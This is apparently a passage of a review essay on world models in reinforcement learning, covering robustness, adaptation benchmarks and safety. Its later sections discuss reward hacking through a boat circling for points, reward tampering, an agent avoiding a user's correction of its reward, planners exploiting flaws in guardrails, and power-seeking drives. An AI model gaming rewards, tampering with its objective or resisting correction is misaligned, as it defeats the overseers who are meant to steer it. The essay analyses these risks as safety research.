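MuZero did better than the Q-learner on new tasks, but it failed at least 73% of the time. Its largest advantage, after training on 10 tasks, is based on only two training runs. After 45 tasks, its lead was seven percentage points, much of which may come from having learned the training tasks better. The experiment didn't include a Q-learner with a model, so the results can't separate the benefit of search from that of learning a model.

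Self-supervision helped most on Procgen but did not help here. Reconstruction made little difference, and the contrastive loss lowered success on new tasks to 17.0% after 10 training tasks and 12.5% after 45. Anand and colleagues suspect that MuZero's data and its reward-based training tie the model too closely to the old tasks, as expected of a value-equivalent model. Discovering the new reward may also be a bigger obstacle than predicting the arm's movements. After 10 million frames of practice on the new tasks, MuZero led 94.1% to 80.1% in the 10-task version but trailed 76.7% to 78.1% in the 45-task version.

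### Disturbed observations

A camera fault changes what the agent sees without changing the world. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) models this with a function ν that alters the observation. The agent chooses its action from π(a|ν(s)), but the next state still depends on the true state s. If the robot is in E and the altered image looks like D, the robot chooses a move for D but makes it from E.

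A dynamics model could help the agent detect that an image is wrong, because it predicts where the robot should be. But if the planner relies on that image, every rollout starts from the wrong state, and each predicted step builds on the error.

In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents on clean images and tested them on images with changed colours, backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. They used six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and four from Robosuite, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, with ten training runs per agent. The table gives average returns on the changed images.

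| Agent | Dynamics model | Extra training for visual changes | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | No | 626.1 | 41.0 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | No | 599.1 | 40.2 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | No | 635.3 | 64.3 |
| SimGRL | No | Yes | 710.2 | 40.3 |
| SVEA | No | Yes | 726.2 | 82.8 |
| SRM | No | Yes | 752.0 | 91.8 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | Yes | Yes | 767.8 | 98.1 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | Yes | Yes | 777.6 | 131.8 |

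Comparing the top three agents is the fairest test of what a model contributes by itself, although DrQ-v2 shifts its training images by a few pixels. DreamerV3 scored slightly higher than DrQ-v2 on the Control Suite and clearly higher on Robosuite, while TD-MPC2 scored lower than DrQ-v2 on both. Having a dynamics model therefore gave no consistent protection. The scores are absolute returns, so they reflect both robustness and how well each agent had learned the task. On finger-spin, DreamerV3 averaged 268 and DrQ-v2 averaged 722, but DreamerV3 scored higher on four of the other five tasks.

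A misread image harms the two model-based agents in different ways. TD-MPC2 plans before each move, so the error distorts the whole search. DreamerV3 acts without a rollout, but the error also enters its running summary of the past and can affect later moves.

Training on altered images made a bigger difference than the choice between model-based and model-free learning. SVEA, SRM and SimGRL are model-free methods that train this way, and all three beat unmodified DreamerV3 by a wide margin on the Control Suite. VIGOR adapts the idea to world models by blending unrelated pictures into half of the training images and teaching the model to make the same predictions from the blended images as from nearly clean ones.

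Both the encoder and the model's predictions need this training. In tests on two tasks from each collection, removing the consistency loss on predictions cut VIGOR's score to 89% of its full value on the Control Suite and 46% on Robosuite. Removing the corresponding loss on the encoder cut it to 93% and 88%. Simply applying strong alterations to every training image gave only 48% of the full score on the Control Suite. All the agents also did poorly when the camera rotated, which VIGOR's training does not cover.

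*RobustZero* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar remedy to MuZero. It trains the network so that a disturbance changes the search's initial hidden state as little as possible. Across 12 environments, including energy systems, transport and simulated robots, the resulting agent withstood random and worst-case disturbances better than earlier methods. As with VIGOR, the robustness comes from how the representation is trained, and standard MuZero lacks it.

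Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use the world model itself to detect bad input. They measure surprise as the divergence between predicted and actual image codes, which DreamerV3 reduces through L_dyn in training. This divergence rises with sensor noise. When an agent has several sensors, the method looks for the combination that causes the least surprise and ignores the other sensors.

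With a single camera, the agent checks how well its model can reconstruct the image. If the error is still more than five standard deviations above normal after the agent tries to remove the noise, the agent discards the image and continues from its own prediction. In the grid, a robot that moves right from E and then receives a blank image would assume it is in F.

In simulated driving, both versions generally scored higher than the other Dreamer-based agents as noise increased. In the tests with several sensors, at least one sensor always worked. The experiments include no model-free agent, so they show a useful way to exploit a world model but not an overall advantage over model-free learning. Ignoring surprising input is also risky, because an image can be surprising when the world really has changed. A robot that ignored its first view of a moved wall would keep planning with the old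 layout.

### Altered physics

A planner that learned its model on a dry floor will still predict dry-floor outcomes when the floor is waxed. It can replan from the cell it reaches after each slip, but a Q-learner also chooses its next move from the cell it reaches. Without further learning, neither has learned to avoid places where a slip would lead to a large penalty. Either kind of agent could use a memory to infer from the first few slips that the floor is slippery, provided it had trained on floors of different kinds.

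*Transfer Learning for Customized Car Racing Environments* (Arockiaraj, Chang and Yee, 2026) compared Dreamer with PPO and SAC in a simple racing game. The agents trained for a million steps on one track and then drove on another with sharper bends. The project was small and had limited computing power, and its figures are approximate.

| Agent | Original track | New track, no further training | New track, after about 300,000 more steps |
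|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 550 | 400 | About the same as without further training |
| SAC | 500 | 350 | About the same as without further training |
| Dreamer | Over 900 | 500 | 915 |

Dreamer scored highest on the new track, but it lost about 45% of its original score, while the other two each lost roughly 30%. At a sharp U-turn it skidded onto the grass and later drove off in the wrong direction. Its clearest advantage was how quickly it recovered with practice.

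Arockiaraj and colleagues also doubled the car's maximum acceleration, weakened its brakes and increased the friction of the grass. These tests appear to include up to 300,000 steps of further training, so they don't measure zero-shot performance alone. Dreamer matched its original performance with the new acceleration and brakes and did slightly worse with the new friction. PPO handled the new acceleration but did worse with the new brakes and friction, and its score with the new friction fell further during training. SAC did slightly worse with the new acceleration, worse with the new brakes and about as well as before with the new friction.

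Dreamer scored highest throughout, but it had also scored far higher on the original track. The three algorithms differ in so many ways that the results can't show whether Dreamer's model, its representation or its more efficient use of data was responsible.

Changing the training objective can also make model-free agents more robust to altered physics. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) modified MPO, a model-free algorithm, to maximise its return under the worst of several possible dynamics. The modified agents outperformed ordinary MPO agents in nine simulated control environments with altered physics.

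## Adapting when the reward or the dynamics change

When learning continues after a change, a model should let an agent that discovers the change in one place work out what it means for every other place without going there. Psychologists tested rats for this ability long before computer scientists tested machines.

### The test in animals and people

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) traces the method to Edward Tolman's maze experiments. In a latent learning task, a rat wanders through a maze and then finds out that one spot now holds a reward. In a detour task, it learns the shortest path to a reward and then finds out that a barrier blocks the path. In both tasks, the experimenter checks whether the rat takes the best route straight away.

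A model-based learner can pass both tests because it recalculates its values from the updated model. A model-free learner fails them however fast it learns. It stores a total expected reward for each place, and in general that total can't reflect a change until the learner has travelled from that place to where the change occurred. Animals pass the tests in some circumstances and fail them in others.

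Adjusting to a new reward doesn't prove that an animal has a full model. Russek and colleagues describe an alternative called the successor representation, which stores how often the learner expects to visit each state s′ after starting in s, with later visits discounted. If M(s,s′) is that number and R(s′) is the reward in s′, the value of s is

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) R(s′)

When the reward in one state changes, a learner that stores its expected future visits to each state can replace that reward and recompute the total. If a barrier appears, however, the stored visits are wrong, and the learner has to relearn them before it can adjust to the detour.

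Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a version for people in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. Each of 17 participants chose between two symbols about 200 times. Each symbol led to its own second stage 70% of the time and otherwise to the other symbol's second stage, where another choice could win money in either case. Suppose someone picks the left symbol, lands in the right symbol's usual stage, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick left again, because left led to a win. A model-based learner becomes more likely to pick right, because right usually leads to the stage where the win occurred. Participants mixed the two strategies, with a median weight of 39% on the model-based one.

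*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) found that model-based planning didn't make choices more accurate in simulations of this task. The task can show how someone chooses, but it gives them little reason to plan, unlike the machine version, which rewards planning.

### One goal loses its value

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, introduced a test called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. The environment has two goals at opposite ends, T1 and T2. At first T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, and the agent trains everywhere until its learning has settled. Then T1 drops to 1. Nobody tells the agent, and every training episode now starts in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave. It can learn that T1 pays 1, but it sees nothing else. In a third phase, it starts from all over the environment again.

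With γ = 0.97, a reward loses half its value in about 23 steps. Before the change, the agent should head for T1 unless T2 is at least 23 steps closer. Afterwards it should head for T2 unless T1 is at least 23 steps closer. In a small environment, a change at one spot therefore reverses the best policy almost everywhere.

Suppose a robot stands 11 moves from each goal. Going to T1 was worth 4 × 0.97¹⁰ = 2.95 before the reward there fell from 4 to 1, and going to T2 is worth 1.47. A Q-learner that has since received the lower reward at T1 still values going there from this cell at 2.95, because it has made no moves from this cell since the change. A planner with an accurate model changes one reward, recalculates the value of going to T1 as 0.74, and heads for T2 instead.

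van Seijen and colleagues scored agents in the third phase by their regret:

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) Δ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of test episodes in which the agent reaches T2 in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that passes every test from the start has a regret of 0, while one that fails every test for 10,000 steps and then passes them all has a regret of 10,000.

The first test used a grid of 25 by 4 cells. The table gives regrets, in thousands of steps, for agents that learned the new task from scratch and for agents that had been through the first two phases. Sarsa(λ) is a model-free method, related to Q-learning, that passes each reward back along a series of recent moves.

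| Agent | From scratch | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Model with full replanning | 7.29 | 0 |
| The same, with five times as many states to learn | 32.98 | 0 |
| Model that updates only the current state's value | 10.25 | 1.72 |

When learning from scratch, Sarsa(λ) performs about as well as the model-based agent that must also learn irrelevant states, but after the change their performance is completely different. Van Seijen and colleagues therefore object to judging model-based agents by how fast they learn a single task, because a good representation can then make up for the lack of a model.

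They then tested MuZero on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart must rock back and forth to climb a hill. This problem is far simpler than the Atari games MuZero plays so well. T1 was at the top of the hill and T2 was at the bottom, at almost zero speed. After the change, MuZero's best regret was 2.24, which was lower than the 7.30 of the model-free Sarsa(λ) but well above the ideal of 0. When learning from scratch, however, that version of MuZero had been slightly slower than Sarsa(λ) (15.21 against 12.55).

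MuZero's regret also depended on how much random noise it added to the policy prior. A noise setting of 0.2 worked best, while 0.1 gave a regret of around 6, and at 0.6 and above MuZero no longer learned the right policy. This fits the prior's role in restraining the search, since a search that stays close to the old policy rarely explores paths towards T2. PlaNet couldn't learn the original task, probably because reaching a goal took 80 to 120 steps, so it received no score.

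### Three similar models, one that adapts

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) identifies a flaw in the regret score. The agent sees the whole environment again in the third phase, so any reinforcement learning agent can relearn the task, and a quick recovery may not depend on a model. This makes MuZero's lead over Sarsa(λ) hard to interpret. The paper's version of LoCA measures return during the second phase, while the agent still gets training data only from around T1. An agent counts as adaptive if its return is close to the best possible both before the change and in this phase.

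They compared three agents in the grid, where a quarter of moves now went in a random direction. All three stored a model in a table and updated the value of one state per step. The first predicted one step ahead and updated a randomly chosen state. The second used the same model but updated only the state it was in. The third updated random states but predicted two steps ahead. All three learned the original task about equally fast, but only the first adapted.

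Sarsa(λ) also failed to adapt, but it earned more than the two model-based agents that failed. It kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1, while they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

A corridor shows how this can happen to the agent that updates only its current state. Suppose the cell just inside the zone had a value of 4, and the next three cells outward had values of 3.88, 3.76 and 3.65. After the change, the inside cell's value drops to 1 and the others stay the same. From the second cell outside the zone, the agent steps towards T1 because 3.88 is higher than 3.65. It then steps back because the cell ahead now has a value of 1 and the cell behind has a value of 3.76. Learning is off during the test, so it repeats these two steps until time runs out. Sarsa(λ) doesn't use the next cell's value. It has stored a high value for moving towards T1 from each cell outside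 the zone, so it goes all the way to T1 and does better than the agent that updated only its current state.

Wan and colleagues' first failure mode is updating values only in visited states, which they think partly explains MuZero's result. MuZero trains its value network on estimates from earlier searches, stored in its replay buffer. Even when it replays experience from far outside the zone, the targets still reflect a reward of 4 at T1. Recomputing those targets with the current model could in principle update the values of these distant states to reflect the new reward.

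The two-step agent has a different problem. Its model takes only the current state and the first action as input, so its two-step predictions depend on the second action the old policy took. That policy headed for T1, so if the agent considers a step towards T2, the model predicts that the robot will then step back to where it started. The agent can't construct a route to T2 from such predictions, however many values it updates.

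This second failure mode, a model tied to the old policy, can go unnoticed on a single task. In van Seijen and colleagues' experiments, agents whose models predicted one, two and five steps ahead had regrets of 42.98, 40.25 and 34.51 when learning from scratch, so looking further ahead seemed to help. After the change, their regrets were 1.68, 24.87 and 34.77, so the five-step agent gained nothing from its earlier training.

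### Stale data or forgotten data

PlaNet has no value function to go out of date, and its model predicts one step at a time. Wan and colleagues tested it and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-link arm that had to reach one of two targets using only camera images. Both agents learned the original task, but neither adapted when the task changed, even with the best settings found in a search.

The cause was the reward model. Both agents train on a large replay buffer, which still held many transitions in which T1 paid 4. A network trained on a mixture of old and new rewards tends to predict their average. If a share p of the T1 data is old, that average is

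4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

which stays above 2 until less than a third of the data is old. Until then the agent still prefers T1, and its planning may be flawless. This is the third failure mode, stale data in a large buffer.

Wan and colleagues also tried emptying the buffer when the task changed, although this signals the change to the agent and LoCA normally gives no such signal. DreamerV2 then predicted the right reward for T1, but its predictions for the rest of the environment were completely wrong. A neural network that trains on only one region can lose what it learned about others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A small buffer causes this fourth failure because new data from around T1 soon replaces everything else.

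Keeping the old data also did lasting damage. DreamerV2 stayed with the worse target even with much longer training in the third phase, when it could reach T2 again.

Wan and colleagues did get one agent, a modified Dyna agent with a linear model, to adapt on Mountain Car. In that model, learning about one state affects few others. The agent got close to the best return after the change, even when up to half its actions had random effects. When they replaced the linear model with a neural network, the agent failed again, and if it trained long enough around T1, it forgot T2's reward altogether.

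### Forgetting only what has changed

A buffer can avoid both problems if it discards old data only where new data has arrived. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a buffer. Early in training, a network learns to place states close together if one action leads from one to the other. When a new transition arrives, the buffer finds stored transitions that started nearby and, if there are already too many, deletes the oldest of them. New visits to T1 therefore help clear out records of the old reward, while the records around T2 stay because no new data arrives there.

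With local forgetting, a neural-network version of Dyna adapted on Mountain Car and in a small grid world with image input. PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted on the two-link arm, and DreamerV2 also adapted when the targets moved between episodes. With an ordinary large buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1, which is what an even mixture of old and new data would give. With local forgetting, it predicted about 1 and retained what it had learned about T2.

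The new buffer was also far smaller. On Mountain Car it held about 30,000 transitions, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. Size alone doesn't explain the success, because an ordinary buffer of the same size failed in the grid world. With the two largest ordinary buffers there, the agent came close to the best return for a while after the change, then got worse. For a time the new rewards outweighed the old ones and the buffer still held data from the rest of the grid, but data from around T1 eventually replaced it.

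Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divide the model instead. Their agent groups states by reward, and in every run it settled on three groups: T1, T2 and everything else. Each group has its own data and model. When a reward in one group doesn't fit what the agent has seen before, the agent deletes that group's data and retrains only that group's model. It still updates its value function with predictions from all three groups, so what it learns about T1 can change its value estimates for the rest of the environment.

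This agent adapted much faster than one with local forgetting. Three full models took three times the memory and computing time of an ordinary agent. A version with one shared network and a separate reward output for each group also adapted, and used about as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent.

Grouping states by reward suits LoCA unusually well, because only the reward in one group changes. Alver and colleagues' agents also passed harder versions of the task with noisy rewards, including one where the zone around T1 became slippery after the change. But the version of their agent that updates only one reward output after the change can't have learned that the floor was slippery. It could pass anyway, because slipping near T1 doesn't affect the best route for an agent outside the zone. Moving a wall somewhere without a reward would be a much better test of whether the method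 copes with new dynamics.

Local forgetting has a similar gap, because the agent learns which states are close together at the start and never revises this. A new wall could make those learned distances wrong. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, and the arm in their experiments needed about 25 actions to reach a target. They expect longer tasks to require better planning as well as better data.

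It is also unclear how far these results carry over to DreamerV3. Alver and colleagues call their agent simply "Dreamer" and take their comparison agents from the 2023 experiments on DreamerV2. DreamerV3 still learns from a replay buffer, so I expect it to face the same choice between stale and missing data.

### Correcting the dynamics

The dynamics change whenever engineers train a robot's agent in a simulator and then run it on a real machine. Real data is slow to collect, and a large world model can easily overfit a small amount of it. ReDRAW, introduced in *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (Lanier, Kim and colleagues, 2025), therefore keeps the simulator-trained model fixed and learns only a correction.

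The world model resembles DreamerV3's, but it has no running summary of the past. It predicts the next code from the current code z and the action a. Leaving out one further input, the corrected prediction is

p(next code) = softmax[ f(z,a) + δ(z,a) ]

The softmax turns scores into probabilities. The frozen network f supplies the simulator's scores, and a small network δ learns what to add to them. In the grid, suppose the agent moves right from B, and f gives a score of 2 to reaching C and 0 to staying at B. The softmax then gives C a probability of 88%. If the real grid has a wall between B and C, δ can learn to add −4 to the score for C, which lowers its probability to 12%.

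Only δ is trained on real data. The codes mean the same thing as before, so the old reward predictor still works and real-world rewards don't have to be measured. The policy is then trained in the corrected model, as in Dreamer.

Lanier and colleagues first tested this on four simulated tasks. They added wind to one and a constant twisting force to another, and reversed the controls in the remaining two. Each agent got 40,000 steps of expert behaviour from the changed task. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues to train the original networks on the new data, sometimes helped at first, but performance always fell as the networks overfitted. ReDRAW reached high returns and kept them through 3 million updates. Fine-tuning the same world model also led to overfitting, so ReDRAW's advantage came from learning a small correction and not from the architecture.

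The correction depends on a good initial model. ReDRAW did worse when its simulator data came from an agent pursuing only the original task, because that agent may never have visited the situations that matter under the new dynamics. Lanier and colleagues instead used an agent that sought out states where the model was uncertain. The results also depended on the data from the changed task. Random actions were only sometimes enough, and with 10,000 expert steps instead of 40,000, ReDRAW could overfit as well.

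A later experiment used a small wheeled robot that had to follow a lane around a track. The agents trained in a simulated copy of the track and received about 17 minutes (10,000 steps) of real driving data from a person who mixed skilled driving with safe random actions. Each method had 20 attempts at a lap. The uncorrected world model's policy got around the track but strayed far from the centre of the lane, while ReDRAW stayed close to the centre. Without real data, DreamerV3 drove off the track on every attempt, and fine-tuning didn't fix this.

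In a harder test, Lanier and colleagues reversed the robot's controls. Only ReDRAW completed any laps, and fine-tuned DreamerV3 failed again.

DreamerV3's poor results have several possible causes. Lanier and colleagues suspect that its failure without real data came from its running summary, because the changed dynamics produced sequences unlike any it had trained on. The robot test doesn't include a fine-tuned version of their own world model, which would have distinguished this problem from overfitting. DreamerV3 also learned from a fixed recording, whereas the Dreamer agent on the new racing track recovered with about 300,000 steps of its own practice. The comparison also included no model-free agent.

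Reversed controls ruin the old policy, but they are also an easy change to describe. Lanier and colleagues think a small correction may be able to capture only simple changes like this. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) adapts simulator-trained world models to messier situations, including inserting a peg and walking on foam or a slippery slope. It reports substantial gains from 15 to 30 minutes of real data.

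When the controls were reversed, the track, lane and reward stayed the same, so most of what the lane-following agents had learned still applied. Even so, having a world model did not guarantee that an agent could use it to adapt. DreamerV3 and ReDRAW both started with a world model trained in the same simulator, but only ReDRAW could combine it with 17 minutes of driving to produce a policy that worked.

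## Whether a world model reduces loophole-seeking

In the tests of adaptation, the reward described what the designers wanted, so an agent that earned more reward was also doing a better job. When the reward is flawed, an agent can earn more while doing a worse job. A well-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress in the race. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that had found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, hitting other boats and catching fire, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

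### The boat race in numbers

Some invented numbers show what difference a dynamics model makes. Suppose that crossing the finish line on the 50th step gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. Near the start is a lagoon where a circling boat hits reappearing targets worth 3 a step. With γ = 0.99, the two returns are

finishing: 0.99⁴⁹ × 100 = 61

circling: 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300

A planner with an accurate model can work out the returns from racing and from circling before the race, and circle in its first episode. A model-free agent has to find the loophole by exploring. If it has learned to race, and exploration takes it into the lagoon once in 200 episodes, it will race properly for about 200 episodes and start circling once its value estimates reflect the higher return. Both agents end up with the same policy, but the planner reaches it sooner.

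Now suppose the planner's model was trained on recordings in which boats passed through the lagoon only once. No target reappeared, so the model predicts that each of the three gives its reward only once. A detour to collect them adds about 9 and delays the finish by, say, 20 steps, for a predicted return of 59. The planner therefore finishes the race, as the designer hoped, but only because its model is wrong. If the boat later drifts into the lagoon and a target reappears, the model becomes more accurate and the agent starts circling.

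Such ignorance prevents the loophole from being exploited only if it is severe. The planner chooses circling whenever the predicted reward for it exceeds 0.61 per step, so it would send the boat into the lagoon even if the model underestimated the reward from the targets by three quarters.

Planning less far ahead, which limits the damage from model errors, doesn't help here. Finishing beats circling only if 100γ⁴⁹(1 − γ) exceeds 3, but its highest value for any γ is 0.74. A planner that looked only 12 steps ahead, with no value function, would predict a return of 34 in the lagoon and 0 on the course.

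### Four combinations of model and reward

A sound reward for this race would pay only for finishing. Combining each reward with an accurate or an inaccurate model gives four cases:

| | Sound reward | Flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | The boat finishes, if the search and the value function are good enough | The boat circles as soon as the planner compares the two returns |
| Inaccurate model | The boat may run aground on a short cut that exists only in the model | The boat may circle, finish out of ignorance, or chase targets that aren't there |

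The short cut is a case of model exploitation. If the model wrongly predicts that the boat can cross a sandbank and finish on the 30th step, the predicted return is 75, so the planner chooses the short cut over the real course.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues formally link model exploitation to reward hacking, but further experience can correct the first while reinforcing the second. A boat stuck on a sandbank earns less than the model predicted, and the next round of training can correct that error. When a boat circles and earns what an accurate model predicted, more data reinforces the behavior. Because the data don't identify the circling as a failure, the designer has to detect it by some means other than the reward.

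A more accurate world model makes an agent better at maximizing its reward, which helps if the reward is sound and may do harm if it isn't. The case for world models as a safeguard against loophole-seeking therefore has to rest on what a designer can do with an agent whose predictions are separate from its objective, rather than on the model's accuracy.

### Judging the future by the present objective

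Circling does not change the scoring system. A more capable agent might interfere with the scoring, which researchers call reward tampering. Suppose ramming a certain buoy triggers a bug that changes the value of each target from 3 to 1,000. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive has an incentive to ram it.

A planner can be built to ignore this temptation. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a rule they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. At time k, the planner simulates future states and scores all of them with the reward function it has now. If Θₜ stands for the reward function's settings at time t, the objective changes from

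Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) to Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The planner still predicts that ramming the buoy would change the score. But it values the targets it would hit afterwards at 3 each, so it gains nothing by ramming the buoy.

Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to show that, under certain assumptions, an agent of this kind has no incentive to rewrite its reward function, however capable it becomes. They assume that the reward function does not itself affect the world or provide information about it, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. They accept that these assumptions may not fully hold in practice.

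The rule can also make an agent resist correction. In one example, a small grid contains rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function at first pays for rocks, and the user corrects the reward function if the agent walks past them. A planner that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. A planner that acts as if its reward function will never change has no reason to avoid the user, so it ends up gathering diamonds. Designers therefore have to choose between an agent that protects its objective from accidental changes and one that lets them change it.

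A world model makes it possible to apply the rule, but the designer still has to build it in. Dreamer and MuZero don't follow it. They learn to predict the rewards they receive, so if the boat hit the buoy by accident, the buffer would contain reward targets of 1,000 and the agent would learn to seek out the buoy. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls the rule an elegant solution but notes that it is easiest to apply when the agent knows its reward function.

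An agent can also tamper with the information that the reward depends on. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) discusses the "delusion box", a device from earlier work by Ring and Orseau that lets an agent alter its own observations. For example, a boat rewarded whenever its camera shows the finish line could hold a picture of the finish line in front of the camera. Hibbard proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then compute its utility from the state of that model. In a good model, the boat would still be in the harbour with a picture over its lens, so the picture would add no utility.

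Hibbard supports this with two worked examples but no general proof. The designer also has to specify "the boat has crossed the line" before the agent has learned its model, and the specification may not match anything in that model. Hibbard accepts in his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that errors in the model will cause errors in the utility function. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Everitt and Hutter, gives an example of an agent that deludes itself even though its utility depends on the state of the world.

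The kind of model also matters. If the picture and the real finish line bring the same rewards, training does not require a value-equivalent model like MuZero's to distinguish them.

None of this stops the boat from circling. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude the "gaming" of a flawed reward function from their definition of tampering. Circling is worth 300 under the agent's current objective, so a planner that evaluates future outcomes with that objective will circle.

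### Replacing a bad reward

Once the designer notices the circling, they can change the reward. If the reward for finishing is 500, finishing is worth 306, slightly more than circling. A planner with an accurate model can then switch to racing immediately, whereas a Q-learner has to relearn. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists this among the advantages of model-based agents.

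The advantage is smaller than it looks. If a model-free agent has a replay buffer, the designer can recompute the stored rewards with the new function and retrain the agent on the updated data, though this covers only the transitions in the buffer. Most model-based agents also have a policy and a critic, which need retraining when the reward changes. MuZero and DreamerV2 adapted poorly in the LoCA tests, although in those tests they had to discover the new reward themselves.

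Switching quickly can also lead an agent to a new loophole. Suppose another bay, which nobody has visited, offers targets worth 3.5 a step, and circling there is worth 350. A planner whose model covers the bay would go straight there from the old loophole. The slower model-free agent might race properly for a long time before it found the bay.

### Reading a plan before the agent acts

A model may let the designer catch a loophole, such as the boat's circling, before the agent exploits it. Leike and colleagues suggest splitting an agent into one part that writes a human-readable plan and another that carries it out, so that the user can review the plan first. They also suggest using the agent's model to ask people about outcomes that have not yet happened. A learned reward function could then mark circling as bad before the boat actually did it.

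Reviewing a plan can reveal a loophole only if the plan includes the behavior that exploits it. If a planner looks 12 steps ahead and replans after every move, the reviewer might see a boat enter a lagoon and hit a few targets, which looks harmless. No single plan shows the boat circling endlessly, because that pattern emerges only as the agent replans. Dreamer doesn't plan when it acts, but a designer can run its policy in the world model and watch what it does for as long as the predictions stay accurate.

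The reviewer must also be able to understand the plan. Many world models predict compressed codes, and images decoded from these codes can be inaccurate, as Guei and colleagues found with MuZero. Leike and colleagues warn that generated videos of situations the agent has never visited might omit important details or be incomprehensible.

Even a readable plan may be hard to judge. A circling boat is obviously wrong, but Leike and colleagues point out that loopholes can resemble creative solutions. Their example of such a solution is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended but that turned the game in its favour, so a reviewer who rejected every strange plan would have rejected it.

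This kind of inspection also doesn't require a model-based agent. A designer could train a world model separately and run a model-free agent's policy in it. The preview would be just as good, and the agent couldn't use the model to search for loopholes. With a model-based agent, however, the designer can also see which alternatives the agent compared and what returns it expected from them.

### Guardrails and the search for ways round them

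Yann LeCun, a deep-learning researcher at New York University and the company AMI Labs, bases a safety proposal on planning with a world model. In slides from a talk, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning." In a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, he contrasted agents that map a state directly to an action with agents that search for actions whose predicted outcome accomplishes a task. The second kind has guardrail objectives in addition to the task objective, and these penalize predicted states that break a safety constraint. LeCun would replace most reinforcement learning with model predictive control, and would use reinforcement learning only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome.

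A guardrail in the boat race could subtract a penalty for every step in the lagoon. With a penalty of 1, circling still earns 2 a step and is worth 200, so the boat circles. Finishing is better only if the penalty exceeds 2.39. Leike and colleagues suggest that blocking an action can work better than a large penalty, because later rewards can outweigh the penalty. Blocking the lagoon would work whatever the targets were worth, but the designer would need to know about the lagoon.

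LeCun's preferred kind of world model makes plans harder to inspect. He argues that world models should predict abstract representations rather than be simulators or video generators. This may well make them better at prediction, since they can ignore irrelevant or unpredictable details. But the resulting plan is a list of vectors, and the guardrails have to detect danger from those vectors.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the full architecture as six modules, all assumed to be differentiable. A planner can then calculate how a small change in each action would affect the predicted cost. This makes the search for actions efficient, but if a network computes the cost, it can also lead the planner directly to actions whose cost the network underestimates.

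Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has criticised the part of the architecture that determines what the agent wants. LeCun's 2022 paper calls it the intrinsic cost, a fixed module that might include equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity as well as pleasure in human company. Byrnes argues that several of these drives work against human control. An agent that avoids a low battery, for example, benefits from securing a power supply that people can't switch off. Removing hunger and pain wouldn't solve the problem, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources.

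Byrnes also doubts that the kinder drives would work as intended. Suppose the designers train a network on labelled video to recognise happy people, then freeze it and use its output as part of the cost. The agent's search may find images that score extremely well but show nobody happy. The critic, which estimates the cost of future situations, also has to generalise to unfamiliar plans, so a planner can exploit its errors. Byrnes calls a safe intrinsic cost an unsolved technical problem that LeCun's paper covers in a few sentences, though he doesn't claim it is impossible.

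The cost module would read the world model's representations, not raw video. These might capture happiness better, but they change as the model learns, while the cost module stays fixed. Lanier and colleagues avoided a similar problem in ReDRAW by freezing the original network, which kept the old reward predictor working. An agent that keeps learning about the world can't keep its network frozen indefinitely. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes named after LeCun's hierarchical version of the architecture, suggests changes that might address Byrnes's objections.

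Yoshua Bengio, another deep-learning pioneer, would separate the world model from the agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and has no goals of its own. One component generates theories about the world, another uses them to answer questions, and both account for uncertainty. The Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

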